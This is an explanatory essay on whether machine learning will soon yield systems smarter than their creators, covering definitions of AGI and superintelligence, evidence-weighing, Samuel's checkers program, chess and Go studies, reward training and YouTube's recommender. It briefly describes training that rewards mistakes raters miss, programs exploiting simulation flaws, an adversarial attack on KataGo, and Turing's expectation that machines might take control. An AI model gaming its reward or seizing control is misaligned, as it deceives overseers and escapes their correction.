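# Will machine learning soon produce systems smarter than their creators? The claim and the evidence for it

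## What the claim says and what would count for or against it

In machine learning, developers build a computer program by adjusting its internal numbers until it fits a body of data or earns a high score, instead of writing its rules by hand. This method produced most well-known artificial intelligence (AI) systems of the 2020s, from chatbots such as ChatGPT to the software that picks the next video on YouTube. Some researchers and company heads forecast that it will soon produce systems more intelligent than the people who build them. If they are right, humanity is close to a crossroads, a period when it can still make a choice about AI that it may not be able to make later.

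People tend to state this forecast in one breath, but it contains five claims that need different evidence:

1. AI systems learn their skills; nobody writes the skills down.
2. Some systems already do a particular task better than the people who built them (narrow superiority).
3. Machine learning will produce systems that do nearly all intellectual tasks better than the people who built them (general superiority).
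4. That will happen soon.
5. A crossroads is therefore near.

Anyone with access to current systems can check the claims about learning and narrow superiority. The other claims are predictions, and each depends on the one before it. General superiority cannot come soon if it never comes, and the argument for a crossroads depends on its coming soon. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives an 80% chance to general superiority ever arriving, 60% to its arriving soon if it arrives at all, and 70% to a crossroads if it does arrive soon. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 34%, so a person can think each step is more likely than not and still think the whole forecast is probably wrong.

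### How developers train a program

A programmer can write a spam filter by hand as a list of rules, such as blocking messages that mention a lottery and allowing messages from known senders. To train a filter instead, the programmer starts with a formula containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and sets them at random. The formula then produces a guess for each email in a set that people have labelled spam or not spam. The training procedure measures how far each guess is from the label, calculates which way to change each number to reduce the error, and shifts every number slightly that way. After enough rounds, the filter also sorts emails that were not in the training set. The developer can inspect every number in the filter and still not know what rule it follows.

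Developers make large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in much the same way but on a far larger scale. The data is an enormous amount of text, and the model predicts the next word or fragment of a word.

Labels require somebody to know the right answer. When nobody does, developers can use a reward, which is a number that a rule assigns to an outcome, such as 1 for a won game and 0 for a lost one, or 1 for code that passes its tests. The system tries many courses of action, and training makes those that preceded a high reward more likely. The developer must be able to recognise success but does not need to know how to achieve it.

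People still write much of the product by hand, including the layout of the formula, the training procedure, the reward and the ordinary software around the finished model. So the claim that nobody writes the skills down is true only of the skills. Hardly anyone disputes this limited claim, and the idea is not new. In a 1948 report, the British mathematician Alan Turing described networks that start out largely random and can be trained for a task. We can predict little from the claim alone, since a trained program may just as well end up worse than its maker.

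### Smarter at what, and than whom

A system can outdo its creators at one task without being smarter than they are, as a pocket calculator does at arithmetic. Trained systems can be similarly narrow at far harder tasks. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, each outdo people in a single domain. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, the company that built both, does not count them as superintelligences because each is limited to one domain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such cases "domain-specific" superintelligence, which *AI as IA* (2025) distinguishes from superintelligence in the strict sense.

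Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, grades performance in a domain as worse than most humans, about as good as most humans, better than all humans most of the time, better than all humans by a wide margin, or optimal. A superintelligence has to reach one of the top two grades in every domain. The scale includes "optimal" because even the greatest intellect cannot beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses.

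General superiority is therefore a claim about a system's weakest skills, or nearly its weakest, whereas a spectacular result shows its strongest, which can be far better. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, and infer that the first system to match people broadly will already be far ahead of them on many tasks. If they are right, no system will ever be equal to people on every task at once, and people will keep arguing about whether "human level" has arrived for as long as some skills lag.

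It is at least as unclear whom the systems would have to be smarter than. "Smarter than its programmers" could mean better than any one engineer on the team at most of what that engineer does, or it could mean better than the whole team. The second standard is much higher, because a modern AI company divides its work among many specialists and can do things that none of them could do alone. In his 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom granted this about companies and the scientific community but still declined to call them superintelligences. He later allowed for a collective kind of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which the EA Forum wiki quotes. It consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Enough copies of a system could together meet that standard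 even if no single copy were smarter than a good engineer.

A system might also count as smarter than its creators because it thinks faster. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity", and kept "strong superhumanity" for a mind of a different quality. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight, even from a thousand years of living as a dog. The distinction affects what counts as evidence, because a system that does an engineer's week of work in an hour is faster than the engineer but may not have done anything the engineer couldn't do.

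### What people mean by AGI and superintelligence

Much of the debate relies on two terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, which writers use loosely. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticizes the literature for often treating them as interchangeable.

AGI usually refers to the lower level. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this leaves open which tasks qualify and how much counts as "most". The definition excludes unpaid work but includes plumbing and nursing, so a brilliant system without a body might not meet it. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "generally smarter than humans", which is vaguer and sets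 no economic condition.

Other authors use different measures. Surveys of experts have often asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning systems that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, borrow from the psychology of intelligence testing and divide general intelligence into ten domains, including memory, reasoning and perception, so that testers can examine each one separately. Genewein and colleagues set AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* requires a system to do any cognitive task that a human can accomplish. No one person can do all of those tasks, so a system that met this standard would already be ahead of every individual.

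None of these is quite the same as being smarter than one's creators. The people who build AI systems are better than the median human, at least at mathematics and programming, so a system could meet the median standard and still be worse than its creators in their own field. Being smarter than them in general therefore requires more than AGI as Genewein and colleagues define it. They mention a level like this, expert performance across a broad set of tasks, and place it between AGI and superintelligence without naming it.

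Superintelligence is commonly defined in Bostrom's 2014 terms, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". His 1998 definition used the best human brains as the comparison and included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, similarly describes it in its petition as outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, gave a more extreme example in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (September 2026), describing a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together.

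Genewein and colleagues offer the most concrete yardstick. By their standard, a superintelligence reliably beats a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so perhaps ten times faster. They allow the experts only the technology of 2010, because better tools make people more capable and so raise the bar for "better than humans". Without such a limit, humans could in the extreme case match any superintelligence by first building one and then handing it the problem.

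This yardstick is based on a mathematical idea, the Legg-Hutter score, which rates a system by its average reward over every task that a computer could in principle pose, giving simpler tasks more weight. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, but it is useful as a concept. If intelligence lies on a continuum, then AGI and superintelligence are regions on it without sharp boundaries, and the precise threshold matters less than the distance between them.

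The choice of definition alone can change a forecast by years. Two people who expect the same progress may give different dates because one is forecasting a system that can do office work competently and the other a system that outperforms a whole research field.

### From Turing to Altman

The forecast is older than the machine learning industry. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper that machines were evolving and might supplant humans as the dominant species. Turing took up the idea in a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He argued that once machines began to think, they would probably soon surpass human abilities, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, though he gave no date.

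In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good, a former wartime colleague of Turing's, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. His attitude was nearly the reverse of today's warnings, since his abstract opens by stating that human survival depends on building the machine early.

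In the essay he presented at a NASA symposium in 1993, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge extrapolated mainly from the steady improvement of computer hardware. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He doubted that humanity had much choice about whether to build such machines, because competition between states and firms would defeat any law against them, but he thought people could set the initial conditions. In a 1998 paper, Bostrom used estimates of the brain's processing power to make the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

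Since then, the people making the forecast have changed and the predicted date has moved closer. On 19 February 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that, on the current trajectory, the company believed it might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence", as Fortune (2026) reported. He said that at some point in its development, superintelligence would run a major company better than any executive, himself included, and do better research than the best scientists. He added that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity might sit inside data centres than outside them, according to Forbes India's *Data centres to hold more intellectual capacity than humans by 2028*. The News International's *OpenAI Sam Altman predicts AI superintelligence by 2028* (2026) records his caveat that he could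 be wrong.

Altman's statement mixes several standards. Outdoing any chief executive means beating individuals in one occupation. The remark about data centres concerns a total, which a vast number of mediocre systems could reach. "Early versions" has no definition, so it will be hard to say in 2028 whether he was right. The same problem affects a November 2026 post by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, in which he wrote that superintelligence "is arriving". Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, which reported on the post, noted that there is no universally agreed technical threshold for its arrival.

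### How much a piece of evidence should count

Probability theory has a simple tool for weighing evidence on a claim like this. The likelihood ratio of a finding is the probability of the finding if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To update a belief, write it as odds and multiply:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Someone who gives the claim a 20% chance puts the odds in its favor at 1 to 4. A finding that is twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false doubles those odds to 2 to 4, which raises the person's belief to about 33%. A finding ten times as probable if the claim is true would instead raise it to about 71%. A finding that is equally probable either way leaves the belief at 20%, however impressive the finding is.

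Failing to find expected evidence also counts against the claim. Suppose the finding had an 80% chance of appearing if the claim was true and a 40% chance if it was false, which gives the ratio of 2 above. If people look properly and don't find it, the relevant chances are 20% and 60%, a ratio of one third. The odds then fall from 1:4 to 1:12, and the belief falls from 20% to just under 8%.

YouTube's software picks videos for a huge audience better than its engineers could by hand. This is strong evidence for narrow superiority but very little evidence that general superiority is near, because we would expect such software to exist whether or not it is near, just as calculators did. Altman's forecast also has a likelihood ratio close to 1, though probably a little above it. The head of a company that needs investors has reason to say superintelligence is imminent whether or not it is, but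 he also has access to unreleased systems and might have been more guarded if they had disappointed him.

Nobody can measure these probabilities for an event that has never happened, so the ratios are judgements and people will disagree about them. Multiplying them can also mislead when the pieces of evidence are not independent. If ten test scores rise together because one new model is better at taking tests, multiplying ten ratios of 2 produces near-certainty from what may be a single fact.

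It helps to state in advance which findings would count for or against the claim, as Vinge did to some extent in 1993. He wrote that if the singularity was not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would fail to automate increasingly complex chip design. Performance did not level off. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades. This favours Vinge's view, but only moderately, since hardware could easily have kept improving even if nobody ever learned to build a general intelligence with it.

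The claim that we are at a crossroads is the hardest of the five to test in this way, because it concerns what people will still be able to decide as well as what machines can do. Genewein and colleagues mention the rival view that AGI will prove a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet and slow enough for societies to adapt. Evidence of such gradual change would weaken the case for a crossroads even if machines did soon become generally superior to people.

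| Claim | A finding that would support it | A finding that would undercut it |
|---|---|---|
| Systems learn their skills | A skill that no developer wrote appears after training, and is absent when developers retrain the system without the relevant data or reward | Engineers remove the hand-written software around a model and the skill goes with it |
| Narrow superiority | On fresh cases, with judges who do not know which answer is whose, a system beats the people who built it | The advantage disappears once the builders get the same time, information and tools |
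| General superiority | One system beats its makers on a wide range of new tasks, including long and ill-defined ones, and no large group of tasks remains where it trails | The same weaknesses persist through several generations of models while scores elsewhere keep rising |
| Soon | Gains on tasks that developers did not train for hold steady or speed up from one year to the next | Each new generation costs far more than the last and gains less on such tasks |
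| A crossroads is near | Decisions that governments and companies could still reverse a few years ago turn out to be beyond their power to reverse | Capable systems spread slowly, and authorities repeatedly correct mistakes after the event |

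## Theory: how a program can outdo the person who wrote it

Ada Lovelace made the oldest objection to the idea that a machine could outdo its maker. In the 1840s she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. The argument is that if a machine only follows instructions, whatever it achieves was already in the instructions, and so in the head of whoever wrote them.

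In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied that Lovelace had never seen a machine that learned. She therefore had no reason to expect one, but that doesn't show that nobody could build one. Another version of the objection is that a machine can never surprise us. Turing answered that machines often surprised him. He thought the objection falsely assumed that a mind which learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. Anyone who has learned the rules of chess knows everything that determines the best move, but still has to look for it.

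A program can surprise people without being smarter than they are. Turing had written a short program whose replies he defied anyone to predict, and it wasn't clever. In his more important reply, he proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. The teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so it would be strange to say that the machine did only what its teacher knew how to order. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. He had taught one simple machine a few things, but he thought his method was too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

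### Samuel's checkers program

In the same year, Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) suggested that a chess machine might well defeat the designer of its program. Nine years later, the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that after 8 or 10 hours of machine time, his program could play checkers, a simpler game, better than he could.

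It chose moves by looking ahead. From the current position it worked out the possible moves, the replies to each, and so on, usually at least three moves deep and never more than 20. Reaching the end of the game this way was hopeless, since by Samuel's estimate even an extraordinarily fast machine would need about 10²¹ centuries to explore every line. The program therefore stopped early and scored the positions it had reached:

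score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f is a feature of the position, such as how freely one side can move compared with the other, and each w is a weight that sets how much the feature counts. The program then worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the program, and played the move with the best score under that assumption.

Samuel supplied a list of 38 features without knowing which mattered or how much. The program used 16 at a time and found the weights itself. It scored the current position directly from the formula and compared the result with the score it got by looking ahead, which is usually more reliable. If looking ahead gave a higher score, the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour and less to those that had counted against it. If looking ahead gave a lower score,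 it did the reverse. It could therefore improve its judgement without anyone telling it the right move.

The program practiced by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for the whole game. When Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's formula. After Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero to get it unstuck. The program played extremely poorly in the first few games. Amateurs who tried it about halfway through the first series of 28 games found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end of the series people described it as a better-than-average player.

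The feat was real but modest. After 28 games the program still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner, and most of Samuel's detailed results come from games between Alpha and Beta, not games against him. Years later, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* described a much stronger version that still could not outplay checkers masters. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* says his work nevertheless left the false impression that checkers was "solved", and that researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years.

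### What Wiener and Samuel disagreed about

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took the program as a warning. Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal Science, that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He wrote that a checkers program needed 10 to 20 hours to surpass its programmer, somewhat longer than Samuel had given, and that its opponents found both its tactics and its weighting of strategy original.

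Wiener was most concerned about speed. People may eventually be able to understand any machine, but if it works faster than they can follow, they may understand what it did only when it is too late to step in. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener still expected that for a long time there would be some level at which the brain was better than machines, though that level might keep rising.

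Samuel answered in Science that September and sided with Lovelace. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. He did not change his mind. In comments drafted in March 1981, Samuel (1981) conceded that computers were taking over many tasks once thought reserved for people, but still called Wiener's fears "almost paranoid" and complained that people were blaming the computer for human failings.

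The two men hardly disagreed about what the program had done. Samuel was right about its goal, which he had set by fixing the rule that having more pieces is good. He noted that with the sign reversed, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces. But he had not supplied the weights that made the program better than he was, because he didn't know them. A person can therefore supply everything a program starts with, including its purpose, and still be worse than the program at achieving that purpose.

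Lovelace's view nevertheless survived in the press. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, told readers of Fortune that a computer's conclusions follow logically from the data and program that people feed into it. That is true, but it doesn't limit how good the conclusions can be. An article in Creative Computing (1977) explained that people can write a program without being able to work out everything it will do, especially when the program learns.

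### Pooling imperfect examples

Samuel's program still depended on an author who could list the features that might matter. Modern systems often learn from examples of what people do, and it seems natural that a program trained to imitate people could at best equal them. Simple arithmetic shows why it can do better. Suppose five judges each reach the right verdict 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

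- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 0.360
- all five right: 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168

These add up to about 84%, so the group is right more often than any of its members. If all five always made the same mistakes, the majority would be right only 70% of the time. If each judge were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right even less often, about 32% of the time.

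In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in chess. They took about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained separate models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned only to predict the next character in a written record of moves. They were not given a picture of the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three settings.

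The result depended on how the model picked its moves. A model of this kind gives each possible move a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the likeliest ones. At temperature 1 it plays each move about as often as the players in its data did, and the researchers proved that in their simplified setting such a model can't beat its best teacher. Its average reward is the average of the teachers' rewards:

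reward of the copy = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k) / k

Near temperature 0, a model always plays the move it rates most probable, which amounts to taking a vote among the players it learned from. The vote can be better than any single player, whereas the average of the players' results cannot be higher than the best player's. Suppose players find the best move in a position 60% of the time and otherwise make various blunders. A model that copies them faithfully also blunders 40% of the time, while a model at very low temperature plays the best move every time.

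At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. The low temperature raised the weakest model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' choices vary less, leaving fewer individual mistakes for a vote to cancel. They measured the variety of moves in common positions and found less of it in the games of stronger groups. They say a player rated 1000 can be thought of as a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that this relationship doesn't hold between players rated 1500 and 2000. A majority vote also can't recover an idea that every player overlooks. Zhang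 and colleagues make a similar point about superintelligence, saying their result is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond the ability of human experts.

Pooling probably explains much of what is impressive about language models, which learn from far more writers than anyone could read. The people who build a system can also be a separate group from the people it learns from. Someone who plays terrible chess could train these chess models and then lose to them, so beating a system's programmers can be much easier than beating the experts who supplied its examples.

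### Search and self-play

A system needs a source of correction other than human examples to surpass the best of them. Samuel's program corrected its quick judgement by comparing it with the result of looking ahead. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, applied the same principle to Go with a large neural network and no human games.

The network takes a Go position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these to explore promising continuations and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. The program plays a game against itself this way. Training then adjusts the network so that its first guesses move closer to what the search chose, and its estimates closer to who actually won. The improved network makes the next round of search better, which gives the network better moves to learn from, and so on. AlphaGo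 Zero started with random play. After three days and about 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

This process isn't limited to the human level, because the program doesn't learn by copying human moves. But it needs exact rules, so that the program can play millions of games without acting in the real world, and a clear result at the end of each game. A company can't replay the same merger a million times, and if it builds a simulation to practise on, the program may learn to exploit the simulation's mistakes.

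Self-play can also leave gaps in a program's skill. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games even when KataGo used enough search to play at a superhuman level, yet human amateurs could beat the opponent. KataGo's strength in normal play did not make it reliable in positions that were rare in its training.

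### Answers that a machine can check

Many problems have no opponent to play against, but their answers are easier to check than to find. A computer can run code against tests, compare the final answer to a sum with the correct one, or verify each step of a formal mathematical proof. Developers use these results as the reward when they train language models, which attempt each problem many times.

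The Chinese company DeepSeek published an early example in January 2025. It rewarded a language model mainly for correct final answers, without first giving it human-written solutions to imitate. During training, the model's score on the 2024 edition of a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Several of the mathematical results that AI companies now advertise also involve problems whose answers can be checked.

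This method can only strengthen what the model sometimes gets right. If a single attempt has one chance in a thousand of succeeding, 1,000 attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success to learn from. If the chance is one in a billion, training will almost certainly never produce a success to reward.

Researchers disagree about whether such training creates new ability or just makes existing ability more dependable. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the originals solved more problems when each model had a great many attempts. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia then trained a model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems the original failed to solve in any number of attempts. The earlier result may therefore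 apply more to short training runs than to the method in general. But even making rare successes dependable can put a system ahead of its makers, if they would not have found those solutions themselves.

The method works much less well where no good check exists. No program can tell whether a historical interpretation is sound, or whether a government's ten-year plan is wise. Developers can ask people to rate the answers, but training then rewards whatever convinces the raters, including mistakes they don't notice. They can also have a second model mark answers against a written list of criteria. This works for a much wider range of tasks, but training then also rewards mistakes the second model misses. Even a precise measure can track the wrong thing. A video recommender's developers can count exactly how long people watch, but that doesn't tell them whether people were glad they watched.

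### From one skill to nearly all of them

Pooling, self-play and checkable reward show that learned systems can beat their makers at a task, and under roughly what conditions, but not that one system will beat them at nearly everything. Breadth matters to intelligence itself, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* treats the range of what something can think about as part of its level of thinking.

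The AI researcher François Chollet goes further and argues that skill is the wrong thing to measure. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what the system already knew and how much practice it had. With enough data, a developer can train a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task, so that skill alone is little evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar task. AlphaGo Zero needed 4.9 million games of Go. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play fewer than 200,000, and could also learn chess over a weekend. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test how well systems handle tasks they have not practised, and scores on the latest version rose steeply in 2026.

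Those scores make it hard to argue that AI systems can only repeat what they have practised. But Chollet's definition also matters less to the forecast than it seems. A system could learn very inefficiently and still beat its makers at nearly every existing task, if its developers could afford to train it on nearly all of them. It would do worse at new kinds of work, for which nobody has data yet. Research is full of such work, so Chollet's test is more relevant to the prediction that AI will take over research.

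Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models in particular will not lead to human-level intelligence. They learn from text, he says, and text leaves out most of what a small child knows about how objects behave. By his rough estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. He also argues that errors build up when a model writes one word after another. If each step has an independent 1% chance of an error that ruins the answer, a 100-step answer comes out right about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step answer almost never does.

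The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the model can't recover from a mistake. Models trained with checkable rewards often recheck their work and fix errors, and a model that writes code can run it to find out what fails. The argument about physical knowledge is harder to dismiss, though it applies more to a household robot than to a program that does mathematics. LeCun's alternative is to train systems to predict an abstract summary of what will happen in a video instead of every pixel. This is still machine learning, so if he is right, the forecast may be wrong about the kind of system and the date, but he has given no reason to think that machine learning will never produce systems smarter than their creators.

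Another objection is that today's models stop learning when their training ends. A new employee gets better at the job over months, but a language model's weights stay the same however many people use it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this in 2025 to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once and then handing written notes to the next student. Models can already work with very long documents and keep files of what they did earlier, and companies use records of past work to train the next version. These methods can teach a model a fact or a procedure, but they probably do much less to teach judgement that is hard to write down.

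A system can update its own weights, as Samuel's Alpha did after every move, but it is hard to do this without damaging what the system already learned. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT trained a model to write its own study material from a passage and then update its weights by training on that material. Its accuracy on questions about the passage, without the passage in view, rose from about 33% to 47%. But as it learned more passages, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones. Companies also have a practical reason to keep the weights fixed, since safety test results are less informative once a model has changed. So the objection is right about a serious weakness in current products that could delay general superiority, but researchers have not found a reason why it can't be fixed in principle.

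Critics such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus have looked for such a barrier. In the 1960s, Dreyfus argued that people process information in ways that digital computers could not. Seymour Papert replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, where he called one of the mistakes he saw "The Unthinkable Fallacy", which is to conclude that no program can do something because one cannot imagine a program that does it.

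Mathematical proofs of what machines can't do would be stronger objections than failures of imagination, and *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists many. The best known follow from the work of Kurt Gödel and Turing in logic, and they show that for any given computer there are questions it will answer wrongly or never answer. Turing replied in 1950 that nobody had proved human minds free of such limits. He added that a person might be cleverer than any given machine, but another machine might then be cleverer than that person. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learning method beats the others on average across all possible problems. But that average includes problems with no pattern, from which people couldn't learn anything either.

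Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues made a more direct attempt in 2024. They imagined an engineer who can draw as many examples as needed of how people behave in different situations, and who has to find a program of limited size that matches this behaviour noticeably better than chance. They argued that, unless computer scientists are badly wrong about which problems are hard, no learning method can do this in a feasible amount of time, because the work grows explosively as the situations become more complex. If the proof held, it would undercut the claim that machine learning can produce anything like a human mind.

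Michael Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), identifies a gap in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. Their introduction is about human behaviour, but the proof in their appendix covers any pattern of behaviour for which a computer can efficiently generate examples. Some of those patterns are infeasible to learn, but this doesn't show that human behaviour is, just as proving that no locksmith can quickly open every possible lock wouldn't show that your front door is safe. To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would have to define precisely what makes behaviour human-like and show that such behaviour is hard to learn, taking into account which patterns real learning systems pick up most easily. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with them that nobody has shown AGI to be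 inevitable.

Even a repaired proof would not rule out the whole forecast, because it would apply only to imitating people. AlphaGo Zero, for example, did not learn to play like a human and would have been weaker if it had.

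## How YouTube's recommender works and what it does better than its makers

Many people every day use a recommender, a program that picks, from a very large stock, the few items to show a given user. YouTube's recommender picks from billions of videos. In *Cristos Goodrow*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview with the engineer who then headed search and discovery at YouTube, the host put the audience at about 1.9 billion users, who watched over a billion hours a day. Google's engineers have described the system's design in some detail in a series of papers, but they leave out things a competitor would want, such as the exact formula for the reward.

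### Finding a few hundred candidates

Goodrow said YouTube's first real attempt at suggesting what to watch next was collaborative filtering. The software recorded which videos the same person watched close together and placed those videos near each other in a large graph. Videos in the same language ended up together, as did sports videos and most music videos, although nobody had told the software about languages or sports. Goodrow recalled a researcher who wanted to study bilingual users because she assumed that YouTube must serve them badly. She looked up an academic topic in English and got English suggestions, then looked up a baklava recipe in Turkish and got Turkish ones. The graph reflected what viewers of Turkish cooking videos tend to watch next, without any engineer having written a rule for bilingual people.

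*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a later system with two neural networks. The first narrows millions of videos to a few hundred candidates, and the second ranks them.

The first network predicts which video a person will watch next. It represents each video by a list of numbers, 256 of them in the experiments that Covington and colleagues reported. To represent a user, it averages the lists for the videos that the person recently watched, does the same for recent searches, and adds facts such as region, device and age. Several layers of calculation turn all this into another list of 256 numbers. The chance of each video is then

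P(next watch is i) = exp(u · vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(u · vⱼ)

where u is the user's list and vᵢ is the list for video i. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, and the sum on the bottom runs over all the videos so that the chances add up to 1. Training shifts the numbers so that the videos people really watched next become more probable. Two videos that appeal to the same people can end up with similar lists even if their titles have no words in common. When someone opens the site, the software skips the full calculation and looks for the videos whose lists best match the user's, because it has only tens of milliseconds.

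### Ranking by expected minutes

The second network has only a few hundred videos to score, so it can use much more information about each one. Its inputs include how many videos the user has watched from the same channel and when the user last watched something on the same topic. The engineers wanted to rank videos by expected watch time per showing, because ranking by clicks promotes videos with misleading titles or thumbnails, which people open and soon abandon. They did this by making one change to a standard method of predicting clicks.

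The standard method, logistic regression, learns the odds of a click, which are the showings that led to a click divided by the showings that didn't. Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and gets 20 clicks, and those 20 viewers watch for 100 minutes between them. The ordinary odds are 20/980, or about 0.02. The engineers' change was to count each clicked showing in proportion to the minutes watched, while each unclicked showing still counts once. The 20 clicks now count as 100, and the learned odds become

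100 / 980 ≈ 0.102

The true average is 100/1,000, or 0.100 minutes (six seconds) per showing. So a method for predicting clicks produces almost exactly the number the engineers wanted.

It works because most showings don't lead to a click. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) derives the general relation:

learned odds = expected watch time / (1 − click rate)

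It puts the click rate at around 1%, which makes the odds about 1% too high. If people clicked on half of what they saw, the odds would be double the true figure.

Suppose a second video with a lurid thumbnail gets 80 clicks from 1,000 showings, but viewers stop watching after 30 seconds on average, for a total of 40 minutes. Its learned odds are 40/920, or about 0.043. Ranking by minutes watched puts it well behind the first video, though it would be far ahead if ranked by clicks.

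Minutes watched can also be a misleading measure of whether people are satisfied with a video. Goodrow told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he once ended up watching the action film Under Siege 2 on late-night television, and would have said the next day that he wished he had gone to bed. After moving from counting views to counting minutes, YouTube began to survey users about videos they had watched, and trained the system to predict which videos they would give four or five stars.

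### Several goals and a biased record

Once the engineers had surveys and likes as well as minutes watched, they had several things to predict. In 2019 Zhe Zhao and colleagues at Google described a ranker that predicted both engagement, such as clicking, watching and sharing, and satisfaction, such as whether users would like a video. According to KDnuggets' *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (2019), the system added these predictions together using weights that engineers tuned by hand.

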